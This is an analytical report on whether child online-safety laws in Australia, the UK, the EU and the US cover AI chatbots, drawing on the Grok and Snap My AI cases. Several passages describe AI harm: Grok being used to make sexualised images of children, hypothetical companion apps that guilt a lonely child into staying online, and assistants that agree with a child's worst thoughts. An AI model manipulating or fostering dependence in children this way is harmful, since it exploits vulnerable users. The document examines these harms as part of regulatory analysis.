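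Many large platforms also seem unlikely to take the offer. To keep users under 16, they would have to give up the endless feed for adults, who bring in most of the advertising money. Age checks are probably cheaper, even with the risk of fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for failing to enforce the rules. A small forum might make the opposite choice, since like counts are easy to remove and age checks are expensive to run. The incentive to redesign may therefore be weakest for the platforms where children spend most of their time.

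A platform that removes only some of these features may still be covered. A British platform that drops its infinite feed but keeps likes, stories and prominent comments is still in scope through the second branch. In Australia, replacing automatic scrolling with a "load more" button probably makes no difference, because eSafety says that a feed can appear endless when it adds material in response to a user's input. Numbered pages seem legally safer, but it is not clear that they are much better for children, who can still keep tapping "next".

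Anna Sabine, the Liberal Democrats' culture spokesperson, called the UK ban "riddled with loopholes", partly because "some platforms could recategorise themselves altogether". The main test should be fairly resistant to this, since relabelling an app does not change its features. The exemptions are more vulnerable. A social app could make its group conversations more prominent and present itself as a messaging service, or a video platform could emphasise music. Ofcom would then have to decide what people primarily use the service for, which is the kind of judgement a feature test was supposed to avoid.

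Sabine also objected that children will still be able to scroll without an account. Australian experience supports her, since most of the children in eSafety's survey who no longer had accounts were still using restricted platforms. The UK government has promised further regulations to stop companies offering features such as infinite feeds to people without accounts. Platforms generally don't know the ages of visitors who haven't logged in, so they would presumably have to give all of them, adults included, a feed that ends, or check their ages first. That would protect children better than an account ban alone, but it would affect many more people.

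### Do these features keep people online for longer?

Experiments give better evidence for the effects of some design features than for others, but governments often speak as if these effects were settled. For example, eSafety's position paper *Recommender Systems* (2026) says that infinite scroll and autoplay "can encourage excessive engagement", which is plausible but leaves out the size of the effect.

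The best evidence concerns personalised ranking. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting American adults for three months around the 2020 election. More than 20,000 people took part on each of Facebook and Instagram. Some kept the usual algorithmic feed, while others saw the newest posts first. On Facebook, people with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut daily time by about a fifth on Facebook, and it cut time by about a tenth on Instagram.

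This result supports the American definitions more than the British one. The chronological feed was still a long scrolling feed, so the experiment shows the effect of choosing and ranking posts but provides little evidence about the effect of endless scrolling.

Evidence on stopping points comes from video streaming. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Schaffner and colleagues studied 76 Netflix users and found that people watched less per day and in shorter sessions with autoplay turned off. An endless feed probably works like autoplay, because it also removes the moment when a person has to decide whether to continue. But autoplay is not on Australia's list of features, and adding it would not bring Netflix under the law, because Netflix users don't post anything.

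Both experiments involved adults, and children may respond more strongly. Neither tested likes or disappearing posts. The Australian minister included those two more because of social pressure than time, so time spent may be the wrong measure for them. Longer use is also not always harmful. eSafety's position paper notes that companies can optimise a recommender for several things, including time on the service, the user's needs or a wider range of content. Australia's definition doesn't distinguish between these aims, so it covers a system that uses a child's account to find a better explanation of photosynthesis as well as one built to keep the child watching.

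### Memory, prompts and notifications

Some features of AI assistants resemble the listed ones. Many assistants can remember details from a user's earlier conversations. Suppose an assistant remembers that a 13-year-old likes horror stories and suggests a new one every evening. The Australian definition of "material" includes text, and a remembered preference is information associated with an account, so on a literal reading the assistant has a recommender feature.

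The company could reply that a recommender selects material that already exists, whereas an assistant writes something new. That argument is reasonable for the horror story, but weaker when the assistant can search the web and uses its memory to decide which articles or videos to show. eSafety observes in its position paper that people increasingly receive recommendations through chatbots and AI search summaries.

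The Australian and British definitions already exclude assistants with one user per conversation for other reasons, so the question makes no practical difference to them for now. New Zealand's bill explicitly excludes general-purpose AI chatbots. But memory could matter later in Australia if an assistant adds group chats and they become a significant part of its purpose, because its memory may already meet the feature condition.

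Follow-up prompts are a closer equivalent of the endless feed. After answering a question, an assistant may offer to turn the answer into a quiz, and after the quiz it may offer another. The conversation has no natural end, and each reply arrives in response to the user's input, much as a refreshed feed does. But few people would call a conversation a "feed", and follow-up prompts are not on Australia's list. If an assistant also shows content from other users, its follow-up prompts might still count, depending on how open the list in the regulations is. The British phrase "persuasive features to encourage users to keep engaging" fits them better.

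None of the Australian, British or New Zealand definitions covers a service just because it sends notifications. This applies even to an assistant that messages a child at 10 p.m. to ask how the argument with her friend turned out, although such a message may be very good at bringing her back. New York's law restricts overnight notifications about addictive feeds, but only for services that already have such a feed.

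### A feed with no other users

Feeds of AI-made videos expose a more serious gap. If users prompt the videos and post them for others to watch, the feed is fairly easy to classify, because it shows content from other users, probably has no end, and may well use viewing history to choose what comes next. The British test would cover an assistant that added such a feed, and the New Zealand bill could too if its exclusion for general-purpose chatbots did not apply. In Australia, the company could still argue that the feed was a minor part of its service.

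The company's own model might instead make every video, perhaps for one particular child. The feed could be just as endless, and more closely personalised because the system would not have to choose from what other people uploaded. Yet none of the definitions seems to cover it. The British definition requires content from other users, the New Zealand one an exchange of content, the American ones media that users generated or shared, and the Australian one social interaction. If the concern is that children cannot stop scrolling, it is hard to see why it should matter whether a person or a model made the video.

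A legislature could fix this by removing the condition about other users. But the definition would then cover television streaming services, news sites and perhaps homework assistants with memory, and the law would rely even more on its exemptions to limit its scope.

Sites where users publish AI characters are easier to classify under a feature test than under a purpose test. A typical site might have a "discover" page that recommends characters and shows how many people have talked to each. A child who scrolls through that page is viewing content from other users, so an infinite list would be enough to meet the British test, even if the child then spends three hours in private conversation with one character. The law would cover the right site, but the owner could probably escape it by replacing the discover page with a search box and removing the prominent social features, while leaving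 the private conversations unchanged.

An AI tutor for schools could have the opposite problem. Schools like progress charts, class discussion boards and displays of how many classmates found an answer helpful. A tutor with these features could meet the feature condition in all three countries, and would then rely on the education exemption to avoid being covered.

### When an agent does the scrolling

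An AI agent can give a child content from social media without exposing her to the platform's design features. Suppose a 14-year-old in Manchester has no TikTok account and asks an agent each morning what people are saying about her football team. The agent looks at whatever is publicly available and returns six sentences, so she doesn't see an infinite feed, a like count or an autoplaying video. This makes social media safer for her if those features were the main danger, but the agent may still pass on the content of a harmful post.

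The British plan to restrict feeds for people without accounts would not necessarily change this. If a platform gave logged-out visitors a page that ended after twenty posts, a child's AI agent could read those, then twenty more from another page or platform. It could order the posts using what it remembers about the child, and offer the next batch whenever she finished. She would then have something close to a personalised, endless feed, though no social media company had built it.

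It is unclear whether the UK regulations would make the assistant's provider responsible for that feed, because the posts come from TikTok users, not from other users of the assistant. The British announcement refers only to "content from other users", so the answer may depend on whether the regulations cover only content from users of the same service.

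## Laws that define services by how content reaches users

The UK's planned social media ban applies only where users can see content from other users. The *Online Safety Act 2023*, a much larger British law, similarly gives companies broad duties to protect children only if their services deliver content in certain ways. A chatbot can be used by a great many children without delivering content in any of these ways. The EU's Digital Services Act also depends on how content reaches users, and it now covers ChatGPT, but only because ChatGPT can search the web.

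### Broad duties, narrow gateway

The British Act regulates three kinds of service:

- **User-to-user services** let one user encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared. Social networks, forums and most messaging apps qualify. A service is exempt if the only user content it carries is email, text messages or one-to-one voice calls, or if users can communicate only by commenting on the provider's own content.
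- **Search services** let a person search more than one website or database. A search box that covers a single shop's website is not enough.
- **Providers of pornographic content** publish pornographic images, video or audio themselves, rather than hosting what users post. Written pornography does not count.

Most protections for children apply to the first two kinds. If children are likely to use the service, the company must assess the risks to them in writing and then reduce those risks. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the duty to assess risks to children began on 24 July 2025 and the duty to protect them a day later.

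How much a company must do depends on the content. The most serious class is "primary priority content", which means pornography and anything that encourages or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. User-to-user services must use systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering it, including highly effective age checks if the service allows such content. For "priority content", which includes bullying, incitement to hatred, serious violence and dangerous stunts, they must protect the age groups at risk. A third class covers other content that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Search services have a lighter duty, which is to minimise the risk that children encounter such material in search results.

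Pornography providers mainly have to keep children away from the pornography. If a chatbot is in scope only because it can make pornographic images, the Act does not regulate what the chatbot tells a child about suicide.

A chatbot company outside the Act therefore avoids a good deal of work, but it is less clear how much protection children lose. In *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content during the first nine months of the Act's duties to protect children.

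### When a bot's words count as a user's

Under section 55 of the Act, user-generated content includes content that a user generates or shares using "software or an automated tool". If a teenager asks a chatbot for a cruel poem about a classmate and posts it on Instagram, the Act treats the poem as her content. A bot can itself count as a user if it interacts with user-generated content and the platform doesn't control the bot.

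Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the output of bots run by the platform itself is not user-generated content, and that user-to-user services only have to act on content that is. If a hobbyist's bot and the platform's own bot post the same dangerous dare in a forum, the hobbyist's bot's post is regulated content, but the platform's may not be.

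For any chatbot, whether the Act covers the service is a separate question from whether it covers what the chatbot says, and the answers often differ.

### The test services under the Act

Ofcom gave its view of the law in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). The letter followed the death of an American teenager who had developed a relationship with a chatbot, and the creation of "virtual clones" of dead children by users of a chatbot platform. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) confirmed that the Act does not cover chatbots that do not let users share content with each other, do not offer search and do not produce pornographic content.

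| Test service | Is the service covered? | Is a private reply to a child regulated? |
|---|---|---|
| One user, no web access | No | No |
| With web search | Yes, as a search service | Probably, if the reply comes from a search |
| With group chats or a feed | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Unclear until someone shares it |
| Published characters | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Yes according to Ofcom, but disputed |
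| Inside a messaging app | Yes, as part of the app | Probably not until someone forwards it |
| School tutor | Only if it adds search or sharing | Same as for other assistants |
| Agent on social media | Probably, if it searches several sites | Unclear for summaries |

When an assistant has one user and no web access, a child's messages to it are content from a user, but no other user can encounter them, and the replies come from the provider's own model. Winston Taylor reached the same conclusion about Replika, which offers an AI girlfriend, and compared it to a game in which players never meet. If the assistant could make pornographic images, its provider would have to check users' ages before showing them, but would have no other duties to children.

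**Web search.** In an example from Ofcom's letter, a chatbot is a search service because it answers a health question with live results from advice sites and patient forums. But the children's duties then apply to only part of what the chatbot says. Suppose a 13-year-old asks how to hide from her parents that she has stopped eating. If the assistant finds tips on a forum and summarises them, the summary is probably search content, and the company must minimise the risk of her seeing it. If the model produces the same tips without searching, the duties don't apply to them. She may not know which has happened, because many assistants determine automatically when to search.

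Even the summary may not count as search results, which the Act defines as content presented in response to "a search request made by the user". Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, questions whether this applies when the chatbot searches on the user's behalf. It would be odd if it didn't, since the child's question prompted the search. Winston Taylor notes that search results need not reproduce someone else's page, so a summary could qualify. The firm also asks who controls the search engine. If an assistant sends queries to another company's search engine, the company offering the assistant might be a customer of the search company rather than a provider of search.

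Adding group chats or a feed makes the whole assistant a user-to-user service, even if hardly anyone uses the feature. This is much more predictable than Australia's purpose test. The content that users share with one another is then regulated, but it is less clear whether a private reply is regulated if a child could share it but hasn't. In a February statement, Ofcom (2026) described chatbot images as in scope if they "can be shared with other users of the chatbot", but a note to the same statement refers to content "shared by users with each other". Under the first wording, a share button could bring almost everything the assistant says into scope, while the second covers only what users actually share.

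**Published characters.** Ofcom treats a site where users publish chatbot characters as a user-to-user service, and it regards everything those characters say as user-generated. The first classification is fairly secure, because one user writes the character's description and others can see it. Rei-Anderson doubts that the characters' replies fall under the law's duties as user-generated content, because those duties concern content that another user may encounter, and a conversation between one user and a bot is private.

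Ofcom's answer is reasonable. Suppose a 16-year-old publishes a character called Luna, and a 13-year-old stranger talks to it for an hour. Luna's creator applied an automated tool, and another user encountered what it produced. But the younger child's messages also shape the replies, so by the end of the hour, little in Luna's replies may trace back to anything the creator wrote.

A company could avoid this argument by writing all the characters itself. If users could share only comments on those characters with each other, the exemption for comments on the provider's own content would probably apply, even though users' private conversations with the characters could be the same as on a service where users create them.

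The UK's Online Safety Act exempts email and text messages but not apps such as WhatsApp, so an assistant inside WhatsApp is part of a user-to-user service. If the app's owner runs the assistant, its private replies are not user-generated content, but a reply becomes user-generated content when a child forwards it to a group. Australia's minimum age law exempts WhatsApp, so the law doesn't cover an assistant inside it.

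An AI tutor that talks to one pupil and consults one textbook database is outside the Act. If it also consults a database of past exam papers, it may technically be a search service, because the definition requires only that a service search more than one database. Schedule 1 exempts services that schools themselves provide for education, but a company that sells a tutor directly to families could not rely on that exemption.

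If an AI agent posts on social media in a child's name, the post counts as the child's, and the platform must treat it like any other. If the agent reads posts on several sites and summarises them for the child, it probably counts as a search service, though the same doubts apply to the summary. The government's December 2026 consultation, described in DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), includes tools that act on a user's behalf, which suggests the government thinks the present rules may be inadequate here.

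### Features that have little to do with the harm

DCMS accepts that two chatbots posing a similar risk can have "different protections in place". This can happen even when the only difference between them is a group chat that the child has never opened.

The conditions do reflect real risks, however. Web search can lead a child to a forum that encourages starvation, and sharing can spread a humiliating fake image around a school. Rei-Anderson argues that the Act is "fundamentally structured" around limiting how illegal and harmful content spreads. Its risk assessment duties refer to how easily, quickly and widely content may spread. These factors matter for a video on TikTok, but have little bearing on a private conversation that affects one child over several months. Parliament passed the Act nearly a year after ChatGPT appeared, but had designed it to limit the spread of content.

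A company can therefore take an app outside the Act by removing risky features. Suppose it builds a separate app for under-16s without web search, sharing or image generation. The app may well be safer than the company's main assistant, but the company would not have to assess the risks that remain, such as the model agreeing with a child's worst thoughts about herself. If the company offered the same restrictions as a setting in its main app, the service would stay in scope.

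DSIT played down the size of the gap in its July 2026 consultation response, saying that the "majority of chatbots most used by children are already within scope". Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more widely than adults do, and that both groups use them for companionship.

DSIT gave no list or figures to support its statement, but it is probably correct. Mainstream assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have been able to search the web for some time, and popular character sites are user-to-user services under Ofcom's interpretation. The services not covered are more likely to be smaller companion apps.

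Even when a chatbot is in scope, its duties cover only the content the Act regulates. Ofcom explained in its February statement that when a chatbot neither searches the internet nor shares its output, what it tells one user falls outside the main duties. DSIT therefore overstated the law when it later wrote that being in scope requires chatbots to act on illegal content and on content harmful to children, such as instructions for eating disorders. A child can use an in-scope chatbot every day and have few conversations to which the children's duties apply, and the gap is considerable for the private conversations that worry parents most.

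In 2026 the government gained the power to extend the Act to more AI services, but only to address illegal content and the use of AI in serious offences. Winston Taylor's analysis suggests that illegal content may be harder to deal with than content harmful to children. To decide that content is illegal, a company usually has to consider whether someone had the state of mind that the offence requires, and it is not clear whose state of mind counts when a model wrote the words. Content harmful to children avoids this difficulty because it is judged by its effect on a child. The Act's definitions of harmful content would therefore suit chatbots quite well, if the duties applied to what chatbots say.

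### What the Grok case showed

Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, is available on the social network X and as a standalone service. In early January 2026, people were using it on X to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

The Act treated the two versions of Grok differently. X is a user-to-user service, so Ofcom could investigate whether it had assessed the risk of such images spreading and removed them quickly. But when someone created an image on the standalone service and kept it to themselves, no other user encountered it. Ofcom said it was "currently unable" to investigate the creation of illegal images there. It could only consider whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography.

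So Ofcom could use the Act against the spread of an abusive image of a child, but not against the company whose product made the image if it was made on the standalone service. Other laws still applied. Possessing such an image is a crime even if it is artificial, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into both companies.

In October 2026, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and set aside the children's duties without making any findings. It had discovered that, only in specific conditions, accounts that had not proved their age could still see some age-gated pornography on X. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. The investigation may still clarify what a social network must do about illegal images from its own chatbot, but it now seems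 unlikely to establish how the children's duties apply.

A smaller case may reveal more about published characters. In January 2026, Ofcom began investigating Novi Ltd, the company behind the AI companion site Joi.com. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) concerns section 12, the child safety duty for user-to-user services, rather than the separate rules for pornography providers, so Ofcom seems to be applying the approach in its 2024 letter. If it reaches a decision, it may have to explain which of the site's content comes from users.

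Both this case and an earlier fine concern sexual material. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* reports that Ofcom had issued six fines under the Act by January 2026, including one against an AI "nudification" site without robust age checks. These cases give little indication of how Ofcom would deal with a homework assistant that gave a child advice on self-harm. By its own account of the law, Ofcom often could not act against such an assistant.

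### The EU's version of the same idea

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, applies to companies that carry, store or help people find information. Three of its definitions are relevant to assistants:

- **A hosting service** stores information that a user provides, at that user's request.
- **An online platform** is a hosting service that also disseminates the information to the public at the user's request. It doesn't qualify if this is only a minor and ancillary feature of another service.
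- **An online search engine** lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject, and returns results in any format.

The main duty towards children, in Article 28, applies only to online platforms that minors can use. These platforms must take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover, are exempt. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU have further duties, including assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to minors and to mental wellbeing.

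Under the EU law, an assistant with one user and no web access is at most a hosting service, because it stores the child's conversations but doesn't show them to anyone else. Adding group chats could bring the assistant under the British Act, which requires only that another user may encounter the content. The same change wouldn't necessarily make the assistant an online platform in the EU, because the content must reach the public, and a closed chat among five friends doesn't. A public feed would make the assistant an online platform, unless the feed is a minor feature.

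A site with published characters is probably an online platform. The EU law has an advantage here because Article 28 concerns children's safety on the service, not just content from other users. Regulators could ask whether Luna is safe for a 13-year-old without first deciding who wrote her replies. But many companion sites are small, so the exemption for small companies may remove the duty where it would be most useful.

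The European Commission published guidelines on Article 28 in July 2025. They recommend that platforms by default make children's accounts private and turn off features such as autoplay and streaks, and that they use effective age checks for pornography. They also recommend that platforms not switch on built-in chatbots automatically or encourage children to use them. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies. They are of little use for a standalone assistant that isn't a platform, even if it closely resembles a built-in chatbot.

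### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Fines can reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover.

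EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because it can respond to users' questions, including by searching the web. On the same day, the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users disseminate information to others. Roblox therefore has some of the EU's strictest duties, although Australia's minimum age law leaves it out.

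ChatGPT's DSA designation may not cover everything people use it for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there. Much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messaging. It might likewise treat search as the regulated part of ChatGPT and leave out ordinary conversation.

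Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could still be covered as one of the "related systems" in Article 34, which requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design and functioning of its service and those systems. That reading seems sensible because search and conversation take place in the same window and depend on the same model. A child who asks ChatGPT for the symptoms of depression and then talks to it about her own has not obviously moved from one service to another. But the Commission has not yet settled the point, and OpenAI could argue that the law regulates search engines, not everything a company attaches to one.

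The designation also does not make ChatGPT an online platform, so it does not trigger Article 28 or the 2025 guidelines. OpenAI has to consider minors only because ChatGPT is very large. An assistant with an identical search function and 40 million EU users would have no comparable duty to assess risks to children. The threshold makes sense for risks to elections or public debate, which increase with a service's reach, but less so for emotional dependence, which may be just as serious for a child using an app with few users.

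Building an assistant into a social network can also change whether the law covers it. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported the Commission's earlier view that a large AI model could come under the Act if a company integrated it into a service already designated. X is such a service, and the Commission opened its own investigation over Grok on 26 January 2026. Because X must assess the risks of its design as well as of its users' posts, the Commission can ask whether X should have released Grok's image tools on the network in the form it did, whereas Ofcom's powers start from the content that users encounter. For standalone Grok, however, the EU law has much the same problem as the British one.

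### Where other EU laws reach further

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to what they do rather than how content reaches users, so it covers even a one-to-one assistant without web access. Article 5 bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

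This rule comes closer to addressing the worry about AI companions than anything in the Digital Services Act. An app might break it by telling a lonely 12-year-old that it would be hurt if she logged off, and so keeping her awake night after night. But a regulator would have to show that the app had distorted her behaviour by exploiting her age, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. That would be very hard to show for an assistant that was only a little too agreeable. Article 5 prohibits the worst conduct but does not require every provider to make its assistant suitable for children.

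Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. This helps, but a child can know that her companion is a machine and still depend on it. The Act has stricter rules for some high-risk uses in education, such as marking that determines a pupil's future, and companies must consider how these systems affect under-18s. A tutor that only explains fractions is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act also bans most systems that infer pupils' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, but the ban doesn't stop a tutor from inferring from a pupil's typed messages that she is upset.

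The proposed Digital Fairness Act would approach the problem through consumer law. The Commission's 2025 consultation on it covered manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation, with particular attention to minors. Consumer law generally applies when a business deals with a consumer, whether the content comes from another user, a website or a model. A rule against addictive design could therefore cover an assistant designed to prolong conversations, as well as the feed of AI-made videos that the social media definitions don't cover. How much the law would help depends on its final definition of "addictive", a term that is hard to define for a conversation.

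In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament named the types of product it wanted to cover. It called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. It did not list general-purpose assistants.

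## Laws that apply wherever children are likely to be users

An assistant that talks with one user at a time and has no web access falls outside both Australia's minimum age law and the UK's Online Safety Act. Laws that define their scope by likely audience still cover it if children are likely to use it.

Most providers of general-purpose assistants would struggle to claim that children don't use them. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports Ofcom figures from November 2026 showing that 81% of British 11–17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months. Of the children who use chatbots, 35% do so daily and more than half use them for homework or hobbies. About 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or to have someone to talk to.

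### The UK Children's Code

Section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* required the Information Commissioner, whose office is known as the ICO, to write a code on age-appropriate design for online services "likely to be accessed by children". The ICO's code, *Age appropriate design* (2022), is usually called the Children's Code. Companies have had to conform to its 15 standards since September 2021.

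The Code explains how the UK's general data protection law, the UK GDPR, applies to people under 18, but it is not a separate law. The regulator must take the Code into account when deciding whether a company has complied with the UK GDPR, and the courts must do the same where the Code is relevant. A company that ignores the Code will find it harder to show that it used children's data fairly, and a serious breach of the UK GDPR can bring a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

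The Code covers services that process personal data, that users or advertisers normally pay for, and that respond electronically to an individual's request. The ICO's *Services covered by this code* includes search engines, games, news sites and connected toys, but excludes scheduled television, which is broadcast to everyone at once. An AI assistant easily fits the definition because it responds only when somebody types or speaks to it.

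Section 123 excludes "preventive or counselling services", so the Code doesn't cover a chatbot built specifically to counsel children, although the UK GDPR still applies to it. The Code does cover general wellbeing apps. It would apply if a 15-year-old described her panic attacks to a general-purpose assistant, but might not if she described them to a specialist counselling bot.

### How many children are enough

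Some earlier privacy laws in other countries covered only services designed for children. Parliament chose wider wording to include the services that children actually use. The ICO interprets "likely" to mean that it is more probable than not that a "significant number" of children use the service. The ICO's *‘Likely to be accessed’ by children* explains that a "significant number" means only more than a trivial number.

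The ICO declined to set a figure, partly because the answer depends on how risky a service's use of data is. A company should consider factors such as the number and share of its users who are children, complaints from parents, its advertising, and whether children like similar services. The guidance gives two invented dating sites as examples. One is covered because it has two million monthly users, including more than 50,000 aged 15 to 17. The other is for people over 50, and its operator finds fewer than 20 under-18s a month among 200,000 users, so the site is not covered.

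Writing "18 and over" in the terms of service doesn't take a company out of scope. If a significant number of children use an adult service, the company must either apply the Code to everyone or use effective age checks to keep children out. Asking users to declare their age will rarely be an effective check.

CIPL (2023), a data policy think tank, objected that requiring every service to assess these factors would be disproportionate, especially for services that everybody needs. This objection is fair for a small online shop but weaker for a large AI company, which probably knows a good deal about who its users are.

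### What the standards mean for an assistant

The broadest standard requires companies to make the best interests of the child a primary consideration in design. The other standards are easier to apply to a particular feature, such as an assistant's memory of past conversations.

Under the data minimisation standard, a service may keep only the data it needs for the parts that a child is "actively and knowingly" using. To answer a 12-year-old's question about volcanoes, an assistant doesn't need to have stored what she said last week about her parents' divorce. Settings must also default to high privacy unless the company has a compelling reason for a different default. This seems to rule out using children's conversations for optional purposes, such as advertising, unless the child has turned that on.

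Profiling must also be off by default unless there is a compelling reason. The UK GDPR defines profiling broadly enough to include automated predictions about a person's interests, health or behaviour, so an assistant that builds a picture of a child's moods is probably doing it. A company doesn't have to let users turn profiling off if the service could not work without it, though the ICO says companies should interpret this exception narrowly. A homework assistant can work without a memory, but the maker of an AI companion could argue more plausibly that its service could not work without remembering the user. The exception may therefore be most useful to the services most likely to make a child dependent, although they would still have to protect the child from harmful effects.

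The standard on nudge techniques only stops companies from steering children into giving unnecessary data or weakening their privacy settings. A chatbot that coaxes a child into revealing her address may break it, but one that urges her to stay longer probably doesn't. Elsewhere, the Code lists "timed notifications that respond to inactivity" among the practices that may harm children's wellbeing. An assistant's 10 p.m. message asking how an argument turned out fits that description fairly well, though none of the feature tests covers such a message on its own.

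These rules govern what a company does with personal data, and only indirectly what a chatbot says. The Code makes companies responsible for content they serve to a child based on her data. It is clearly relevant if an assistant remembers that a girl worries about her weight and suggests a fasting plan. It is much less relevant if she asks for a fasting plan and the assistant knows nothing else about her. Her question may itself be personal data, but treating every answer to a question as profiling would stretch the term.

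### Snap's My AI

Snap launched My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat, for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all British users on 19 April. It ran on OpenAI's technology. When a user typed a message, Snap sent OpenAI the message, some of the user's earlier messages, an indication of whether the user's stated age was between 13 and 17, and sometimes the user's city. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), about 35.5% of the chatbot's daily British users in its first seven weeks were aged 13 to 17.

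The ICO investigated whether Snap had properly assessed the risks of My AI before launching it. The UK GDPR requires companies to write a data protection impact assessment before using data in a way likely to create high risks for people. *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) announced the ICO's provisional view that Snap's assessment was inadequate, particularly for children. The ICO alleged that Snap had failed to consider the risks of showing advertisements to teenagers, of handling sensitive information on a large scale, and of teenagers not understanding how the chatbot used their data. It also alleged that Snap should have consulted the ICO first, because four versions of the assessment seemed to conclude that a high risk to 13–17-year-olds remained. The ICO proposed to stop Snap from processing British users' data for My AI until it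 produced a compliant assessment.

Snap sent a fifth version in November 2023. It considered each of the Code's 15 standards in turn and identified, among other risks, that teenagers might rely on My AI for emotional support and become isolated. The measures it described for teenagers included:

- treating each user as the lower of their declared age and the age Snap had inferred, and instructing the chatbot to respond accordingly
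- telling teenagers to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer
- letting parents see whether their child was using My AI, and later letting them turn it off
- making the chatbot refuse to write essays.

In December, Snap also revised the notice that users saw when they first opened My AI. It had earlier removed a warning against sharing sensitive information from that notice, despite evidence that users were sharing it.

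The case ended in May 2024 without an enforcement notice. The ICO found that the fifth assessment complied with the law and accepted a Snap executive's signed explanation that the earlier conclusions about high risk were a mistake. In a closing statement, the ICO (2024) called the investigation a "warning shot for industry".

The result was useful because it led a company to think about emotional reliance on a chatbot in 2023, well before most legislators did. But the ICO judged whether Snap had assessed the risks, and did not endorse its conclusions. For example, Snap thought people would probably be more tentative with My AI than with a search engine, and the ICO expressly made no finding on that. It also made no finding on whether Snap's wider use of data for My AI was lawful. A chatbot could therefore pass the same examination and still be bad for some of its teenage users.

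### British changes since the Snap case

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put part of the Code's approach into legislation. DLA Piper's *UK: Protecting children online* (2026) explains that section 81 requires services that children are likely to access to build "children's higher protection matters" into their design. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information*, companies must consider how best to protect and support children, that children may be less aware of the risks of sharing data, and that their needs change with age. The first could matter for assistants because it covers how to support children while they use a service, though it is still part of a data protection duty.

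The ICO revised its general guidance on children's data on 15 May 2026, according to its *Children and the UK GDPR*, but has not yet updated the Code itself. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that regulations in force since 12 May also require the Commissioner to write a code on AI, and a legal commentary on Mondaq notes that this code will include good practice on children's data. *Personalization of AI chatbots becoming focus of UK data watchdog, official says* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in the same month that the ICO was interested in how chatbots gather and use information about individuals over time. If the AI code covers memory in detail, it could settle much of the uncertainty about profiling.

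Enforcement has moved towards age checks. In 2026 the ICO fined a company that allowed teenagers onto its service but had not assessed the risks to children before January 2025, according to Mondaq's *ICO continues to show teeth when it comes to protecting children’s data*. In March the ICO and Ofcom jointly said that services with a minimum age must enforce it effectively, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Joint ICO/Ofcom statement on age assurance*.

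In the ICO's most recent work on AI companies, ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made or promised changes such as clearer information about how they use personal data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). None of the changes was specifically about children.

### American and Brazilian versions

California copied the British phrase in its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which the trade group NetChoice has been challenging in court on free speech grounds. Maryland passed a similar law in 2024, as did Nebraska and Vermont in 2025. All four laws protect under-18s, but they define the audience differently and add limits based on a company's business.

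| Law | Audience condition | Main business condition |
|---|---|---|
| **UK Children's Code** | More than a trivial number of children probably use it | None based on size |
| **California** | Children's use is reasonable to expect from listed signs, such as a significant number routinely using it | Large revenue, or extensive collection or sale of personal data |
| **Maryland** | Similar signs, or the company knows or should know that a user is a child | Similar to California |
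| **Vermont** | Signs include an audience of which at least 2% are aged 2 to 17 | Most revenue comes from online services |
| **Nebraska** | More than 2% of users are minors | Revenue or data thresholds |
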